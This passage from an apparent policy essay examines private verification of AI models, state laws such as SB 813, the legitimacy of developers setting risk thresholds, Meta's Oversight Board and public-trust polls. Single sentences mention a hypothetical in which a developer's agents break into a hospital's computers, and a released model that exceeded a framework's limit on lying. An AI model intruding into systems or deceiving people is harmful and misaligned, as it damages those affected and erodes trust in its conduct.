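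| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress since July 2026 | The largest frontier developers, every six months | Department of Commerce | Whether the developer is reducing catastrophic risk |

California enacted SB 813 as a voluntary system for designating organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods. No developer has to use a designated organisation, and Kalkar and colleagues record no liability shield in the enacted law. Some accounts of SB 813 are wrong or out of date. LawAI, for example, reports that the bill failed, and says it would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. A different agency runs the enacted system.

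That makes SB 813 weak as regulation but a fairly pure attempt to prepare for regulation. California is building a list of qualified verifiers before it requires anyone to hire one. Illinois did the reverse, requiring audits without naming anyone to decide who is qualified to do them. The two laws could complement each other, since a developer that needs an auditor for Illinois in 2028 could pick one that California has designated. But it would not have to, and a developer that wanted an easy audit would have a reason to choose a different auditor.

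Connecticut has come closest to Ball's exchange. A company that passes verification can use the result as evidence in a civil case, though it can still be sued and lose. How much this weakens the incentive to be careful will depend on how judges and juries treat this evidence, and there are no cases yet. If the pilot attracts several companies, it should at least show whether a modest legal benefit is enough to persuade developers to volunteer.

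Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Virginia has told a state commission to study whether IVOs would be useful. A bill in Ohio would let the attorney general license them and revoke a licence if an organisation lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. This provision is sensible because tests in this field go out of date so quickly. An earlier federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have protected IVOs themselves from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would help small evaluators that could not survive a single large claim, but it would also shield verifiers from liability for ordinary carelessness.

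Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these schemes concentrate on frontier companies and catastrophic risk, and so follow an agenda largely set by the developers. Connecticut's is the main exception. Their objection complicates the hope that private provision will prepare the way for public rules, because a law built on private methods is likely to cover the same risks as those methods. If evaluators spend five years learning to test whether models help with weapons, legislators will find plenty of experts on weapons and hardly any on the effects of using models to screen welfare claims.

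Developers may also help write that statute. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the bill would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A law with such a high threshold could replace a stricter one, much as a modest voluntary programme did in the experiments, even though a company that drafts a law is not trying to prevent all legislation.

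### Developers choosing their own referees

LawAI mainly objects that under most IVO schemes the developer would choose and pay the organisation that certifies it. The environmental auditors in Gujarat showed how lenient a verifier can become under that arrangement. Government licensing of verifiers does not remove the problem, because a developer can still pick the most lenient licensed firm.

Letting developers choose their verifier also has benefits. A developer with a single compulsory verifier would have no remedy if that verifier was slow, incompetent or careless with secrets, as a public regulator can be. Listed companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, and most people still find audited accounts more useful than unaudited ones. But financial auditors must follow detailed public standards, and an inspectorate can punish them. AI verifiers so far have very few such standards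 and very little such oversight.

Another reply is to have someone other than the developer choose the verifier, as under Kalkar and colleagues' pooled fund. This fits compulsory schemes such as the FRONTIER AI Act much better than voluntary ones, because a developer that dislikes its assigned verifier can leave a voluntary scheme. Connecticut could assign verifiers only if its courtroom benefit were valuable enough to keep companies in the scheme, and a benefit that large would be more likely to make them careless.

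LawAI would drop the referee and require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would then have its own money at stake, as the fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories did. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would be charging too little for the risk it covered and would not last long if claims were common. However, insurance is a poor safeguard against catastrophes. It is also incompatible with the immunity from lawsuits that Ball offers as a reward, because a developer that cannot be sued has no liability to insure. A legislature that wanted to use both ideas would have to apply them to different harms.

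## By what right companies perform public functions

Paying for liability insurance might make a developer more careful than choosing its own verifier would. But people affected by an AI model could accept that its tests were strict and still ask what right a private company has to decide how much danger they must accept.

### Having the right to rule and seeming to have it

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. The sociologist Max Weber traced this belief to tradition, faith in a particular leader or trust in the legality of the rules (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Political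 Legitimacy*, 2010).

Public acceptance and the right to exercise power are different kinds of legitimacy, and an institution can have either without the other. An elected parliament may set up a regulator that everybody hates, and a popular company may have no right to impose anything. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that people saw even online censorship as more legitimate when it had proper legal form, despite the lack of independent courts or guaranteed rights. This finding explains why people may accept censorship, but it is not a reason to think censorship is rightful.

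Normative legitimacy is a lower standard than justice. Buchanan and Keohane argue that people disagree too much about justice to limit their support to perfectly just institutions, and that progress towards justice requires institutions that work. A developer's safety rule could therefore be legitimate despite having flaws.

A developer does not need a right to rule to give advice. A hospital that follows a developer's safety guidance because the guidance is good treats the developer as an adviser. An authority claims that people have a reason to follow its rules even when they disagree with them, as club members do because they agreed to do so when they joined. A developer that publishes a test result is giving advice. If it also decides what level of biological risk is acceptable and releases the model, other people are subject to that decision whether or not they agree.

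### A say, a fair procedure and good results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf first distinguished two sources of democratic legitimacy in 1970. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), he explains them using two phrases from Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. Input legitimacy is "government by the people", meaning that binding decisions should come from the real preferences of the people they bind. Output legitimacy is "government for the people", meaning that decisions should solve those people's common problems without sacrificing minorities or serving officials' own interests.

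Vivien Schmidt thought this left out the process between the public's demands and the government's decisions. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010), she called the quality of that process throughput legitimacy. It depends on whether decision-makers work efficiently, answer for what they do, let citizens see how they reach decisions and listen to organised groups.

Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about governments, which know roughly who their citizens are. An AI developer's decisions can affect people almost anywhere, so anyone applying these ideas to a company must first ask who should have a say and whose interests count.

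| Service | Input | Throughput | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Do people exposed to the danger help choose which harms to test for and how much risk is acceptable? | Can outsiders see the method, question the result and learn who paid? | Does the test stop dangerous models without blocking safe ones? |
| Standard | Can small companies, users and people in other countries help write it? | Do the writers publish drafts, give reasons and answer objections? | Does it work, and does it protect people who do not use the product? |
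| Mediation | Do the parties, and others whom a deal would affect, choose the mediator and the terms? | Does each side understand the process and get an equal chance to respond? | Does the agreement last and leave people better off? |

Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4 was strongest on output legitimacy, because the company applied stricter safeguards when its tests could not rule out a serious danger. Its throughput legitimacy was mixed, since it followed a published policy but judged its own results. It had almost no input legitimacy, because the people a biological attack would have killed had no say in the threshold for those safeguards.

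The Model Context Protocol has produced good results for the software companies that chose it, but people whose private data might leak through it had very little say in developing it.

Mediation can more easily have input legitimacy, because the parties are free to refuse. Scharpf cites a Roman legal maxim that people who have consented cannot complain of a wrong. He also points out that when consent is required, the search for agreement may prevent any effective solution. And the parties can consent only for themselves. If a government and a rebel group divide up a valley, the families who farm it may not have agreed to the division.

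These sources of legitimacy can strengthen one another, as Schmidt argues. For example, Kiswahili speakers who help design a test have more of a say in it and may also notice errors that foreign designers would miss. At other times these sources conflict, as when openness about a biological-weapons test would help an attacker.

### The argument against private authority

The case against letting companies decide these matters runs as follows:

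1. Anyone who imposes rules or serious risks on people without their consent needs authorisation from a public that includes them.
2. Developers' tests and standards impose such rules and risks.
3. No such public has authorised the developers to do this.
4. The developers' authority is therefore defective.

The philosopher John Simmons distinguishes showing that an institution is worth having from showing that it has a right to be obeyed. A developer's tests may be far better than no tests, even if the developer lacks that right. If the argument against the right succeeds, it is a reason to put somebody else in charge of certain decisions, but not a reason to stop testing.

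### Customers who can leave

Developers can answer that their tests and standards bind nobody, since a customer who dislikes one company's safety rules can buy from another. This is a good answer for many everyday decisions. If a chatbot refuses to write a violent story, the user can try another chatbot, and the refusal hardly needs a public vote.

People who were never customers cannot protect themselves this way. Nobody can avoid an engineered virus by cancelling a subscription.

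Even customers may have little choice. Buchanan and Keohane argue that staying out of the World Trade Organization would harm weak democratic states so much that joining is hardly voluntary, and that consent confers legitimacy only if it is substantially voluntary. A small software company whose customers all use the same protocol is in a similar position, though it has much less at stake than a country.

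### Deferring to experts

The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority seems to favour developers. He held that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by relying on their own judgement. A parent who wants to give a sick child the right dose of medicine does better to follow a pharmacist than to guess, and nobody needs to elect the pharmacist. If developers know best whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen, Raz's theory supports trusting them on that question.

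The pharmacist and the parent want the same thing, but people have different reasons for accepting or refusing the risks of AI. A patient waiting for a new drug may accept a danger that a healthy neighbour would not. The developer has its own reason to accept the danger, since it earns money from the release. Expertise in measuring the risk does not give any one of them the right to choose for the others.

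Developers are also not the only experts. Governments can employ people who know how to test models, or pay outside evaluators. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) analyses essays that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published in autumn 2024. Barkett argues that both men present their companies as central to a good future without openly defending that position, although the companies have no formal democratic accountability. We cannot tell from two essays how many readers were persuaded, but it is sensible to be wary when developers promote the idea that only they are competent to govern AI.

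### Results in an emergency

A developer that discovers its agents breaking into a hospital's computers should shut the agents down at once, and it would be absurd to require a public consultation first.

Buchanan and Keohane normally expect a legitimate institution to avoid persistent serious injustice, provide benefits that no feasible alternative could clearly improve on, and live up to its own declared goals and procedures. In urgent cases, they allow an institution to fall short for a time if the alternatives are grim and it is able and willing to correct its faults.

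An emergency justifies private action until a public body can take over, but not a private threshold that stays in place for years while legislators have time to replace it. Meta and Nvidia, whose heads opposed the White House's plan for a regulator, helped to prevent public regulation, so they cannot fairly use its absence to defend their own authority. A developer that has campaigned for effective public rules has a stronger claim to this defence.

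Developers also have difficulty meeting the requirement that institutions keep to their own procedures. xAI released a model that exceeded the limit on lying in its week-old framework, and four leading companies weakened their promises to pause. Changing a policy is sometimes reasonable, but a company that abandons a safeguard when it becomes expensive gives people much less reason to rely on its judgement in a crisis.

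Public authorities can also cause serious harm. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Dutch authorities used an algorithm that wrongly told tens of thousands of families to repay child benefits, pushing them into poverty. The scandal forced the government to resign. The resignation did not undo the harm, but it shows that public authorisation gives people a way to remove the ministers they voted into office. Shareholders can dismiss a developer's chief executive and courts can award damages, but people harmed by a badly chosen safety threshold have no vote on who sets the next one.

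### Weak and repressive states

The argument can look naive in countries where the government has little legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane accept part of this objection. A state that systematically violates its people's human rights has no legitimacy to pass on to another institution by consenting to it. A developer does not need such a government's permission to refuse to help it spy on dissidents, and permission to help would not make the spying right.

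A government's lack of legitimacy does not give a company the right to rule in its place. *Governance, Normativität und begrenzte Staatlichkeit* (Ladwig, Jugov and Schmelzle 2007) argues that areas of limited statehood lack an authority with final responsibility for including everyone affected. A company does not become such an authority just by providing a service, because it can choose its customers, ignore people who speak an unprofitable language and leave when it likes.

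Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty simply because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. A developer that could afford to test every model in Kiswahili does not automatically have a duty to do so. Paying for the tests would also not entitle it to decide what risks Kenyans should accept.

A state can also be weak without being repressive. An elected government with nobody able to test a frontier model lacks the means to regulate but still has the right to decide. Outsiders can respect that right by lending the government evaluators and equipment, rather than sending a finished certificate and expecting it to sign.

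### Whether any public has authorised the developers

California, New York and Illinois let large developers set the thresholds in their own safety frameworks. A developer can reasonably say that elected legislators there have delegated the decision to it. This is a serious objection to the claim that no public has authorised developers, although the legislatures may have left the thresholds open only because they could not agree on them.

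People outside California did not elect its legislators. Scharpf describes the same problem in 1990s Europe, when the German central bank's interest rates could put people out of work in France, though nobody there had chosen the policy. Buchanan and Keohane add that even good democracies tend to neglect the legitimate interests of foreigners. Californian approval therefore gives a threshold some legitimacy in California but very little elsewhere.

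The argument against private authority is weakest when companies run tests that only inform people or offer mediation that everyone affected is free to refuse. It succeeds against companies that set lasting limits on how much danger other people must accept, particularly if those people live under a different government.

### An evaluator that is never wrong

Suppose a private evaluator is always right about what a model would do, but never explains how it knows and offers no appeal or public vote. A government has to decide whether to let this evaluator approve or ban models.

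Raz's theory suggests that the government should usually obey the evaluator, since it would make more mistakes on its own. People leave a building when a smoke alarm goes off without asking for an explanation, but they know from experience with fires that smoke alarms work. With a real evaluator, outsiders need access to the evidence because they cannot otherwise tell a reliable judge from a lucky one. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information needed to assess it. The thought experiment removes this reason for access by assuming that everyone knows the evaluator is accurate.

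Countries could disagree about whether to approve a model even if the evaluator predicted its effects correctly. Suppose a model would save 5,000 lives a year through better medicines but had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an epidemic that kills 20 million people. The epidemic risk amounts to an expected 2,000 deaths a year (20,000,000 ÷ 10,000), so on average the model would save 3,000 lives a year. One country might approve it for that reason. Another might refuse any avoidable chance of such a disaster, or object that the patients would be rich and most of the victims poor.

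The evaluator's accuracy about facts cannot settle this disagreement. If it were also always right about morality, the case for obeying it would be much stronger, but nobody has proposed a way to build or recognise such an evaluator. The government should therefore accept the predictions, leave the decision to people who must explain it and can lose office over it, and keep the power to stop using the evaluator.

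### A mediator that only one side trusts

In a hypothetical civil war that kills 100 civilians a week, an AI company that sells software to the government offers to mediate. Only the government trusts the company, but the rebels are losing and nobody else has offered, so they agree to talk. The company helps the two sides reach a ceasefire, which stops the killing.

The company had no right to rule either side, but it did not need one because both could refuse its proposals. The rebels were under heavy pressure, so their consent was not fully free. But the pressure came from the war, not the mediator, and the war would have continued if the company had been sent away. Saving 100 lives a week is a strong reason to let the mediation continue, even if a mediator both sides trusted would have been better.

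Success in stopping the fighting does not entitle the company to decide what happens next. As the immediate danger passes, good results do less to justify its role, and consent matters more. If it offered to rule on who had broken the ceasefire, it would become an arbitrator whose decisions could send people to prison or restart the war, so it would need the rebels' real agreement to its authority. If it proposed a new constitution, the villagers and refugees who had no seat at the talks would also have a claim to be heard.

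The company could reduce the problem by adding a joint mediator whom the rebels helped choose. If it refused to share control when a suitable person was available, it could no longer use the excuse that nobody else would help.

### Abiri's principles

Abiri uses legitimacy in the sociological sense and asks what would lead people to recognise rules for AI as rightful. A well-behaved model is not enough, because people also care who made the rules and whether they can challenge a decision. Social media companies, for example, let far more people publish but still faced public anger over who controlled what others saw.

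Abiri proposes principles of integration, familiarity and contestation. Integration means making important rules in institutions that people already recognise as representing them, such as a legislature, a public agency or a professional body with public duties. A statute, or an industry code supervised by a regulator, would then set a developer's threshold for biological risk. The institution would publish its reasons, review the rule on a schedule and have to answer petitions to change it.

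Familiarity means explaining the rules in forms that people know how to use. A thousand pages of test results might satisfy a researcher but leave everyone else no better informed. Abiri suggests a plain-language rulebook with stable categories and a record of changes, along with more detailed documents for specialists.

Contestation lets people affected by a decision get a credible review of it. They need to know how to complain, to get an answer by a deadline from someone impartial who can see the evidence, and to receive a remedy if they are right. Complaints should also lead to better rules.

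### What Meta's Oversight Board can and cannot do

Abiri's main example of private authority is Meta's Oversight Board, which works much like a court. The Board publishes its reasons and tries to treat similar cases alike. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations about general policy do not.

The Board's best-known case concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook had suspended indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. That May, the Board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. It told the company to choose a proper penalty within six months, and Facebook set a term of two years. The Board improved throughput legitimacy by making a powerful company explain itself and follow its own rules.

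The same case showed how much the Board depended on the company. Facebook refused to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions, including some about whether Facebook's design had made Trump's posts more visible. Abiri cites the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who similarly concluded that the Board improved transparency but that its reliance on Meta limited its independence, its access to data and its effect on later policy. When Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the Board could criticise the company for acting hastily but could not reverse the change.

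Better procedures also could not justify Meta's control over so much public speech. Abiri argues that a body like the Oversight Board can legitimate how a company uses its power, but not the fact that the company has it. The Board partly satisfies the principle of contestation and contributes something to familiarity, but it does not provide integration, because Meta wrote the charter and no public adopted it.

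A developer that set up a similar board for AI safety would face the same limit. The board could check whether the company had followed its framework, hear complaints from employees and publish its reasons. This would be useful, especially if the company could not withhold evidence, but it would not entitle the company to decide how much risk everyone else should accept.

Abiri's remedy is to give the public control over the most important rules. Anthropic trains its models to follow a written set of principles it calls a constitution. Abiri would have a public body adopt such a document after open debate, with help from randomly selected citizens, and let auditors check models against it. Countries could add their own rules to a shared set.

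This answer is attractive for a country whose institutions people trust, but less helpful where nobody agrees on which institution represents the public. Dozens of national constitutions could also place incompatible demands on one model. Abiri's evidence comes mostly from courts, government agencies and social media, so it is uncertain how much public authorship would change people's acceptance of AI. And because the principles aim at recognition, a company could imitate them with consultations that change nothing. Abiri calls this "legitimacy-washing" and insists that reviewers must have real power, but the public may not always notice when reviewers lack it.

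### Whom the public trusts

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, by Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) of the research organisation RAND, reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from RAND's national panel, conducted in March and April 2025. Seventy-eight per cent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10. When asked whom they would trust most "to manage and operate" such systems, more respondents chose "None of the above" than any other answer. Of those who did choose an arrangement, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or one between government and business.

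Sargent and colleagues interpret "None of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have meant that they trusted nobody on the list. The question also asked about running AI systems, and a person might trust a company to run one without trusting it to write the safety rules.

Fathom, the non-profit behind model laws on independent verification organisations, commissioned a poll on whom Americans trust to govern AI. Forbes Tate Partners surveyed 2,036 people online between 29 January and 4 February 2026, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Fathom's summary, *AI Governance*, reports 71 per cent for independent experts, 61 for technology companies, 51 for federal agencies and 37 for elected officials, but does not give the question's exact wording.

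Fathom has an interest in this result. Its *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* promotes these verifiers, and its *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* acknowledges that the group publicised the new poll while state legislators were considering bills on such verifiers. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and it takes no corporate donations, so it does not appear to be speaking for the developers. But people who tell a pollster they trust independent experts have not necessarily endorsed experts whom a developer chooses and pays.

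Fathom's polls show a rise in trust, but their figures for government are not comparable. The earlier poll (Fathom 2025) reported 56 per cent for experts, 50 for technology companies and 35 for "the federal government", while the later one asked about federal agencies and elected officials separately.

Gallup asked Americans about particular tasks, which makes its survey a useful check on Fathom's. In Gallup's survey, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to run safety tests, which supports Fathom's main finding. On who should make the rules, 54 per cent chose the US government and 53 per cent chose companies working together, so some people must have chosen both. Only 16 per cent would let each company write its own rules. Fathom's figure of 61 per cent for technology companies therefore should not be taken as permission for a developer to set its own limits.

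Americans' distrust of their politicians may not be typical. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own country and 37 per cent trusted the United States. Pew did not ask about companies, but given these figures, approval from the US government would probably do little to make an American developer's rules acceptable abroad.
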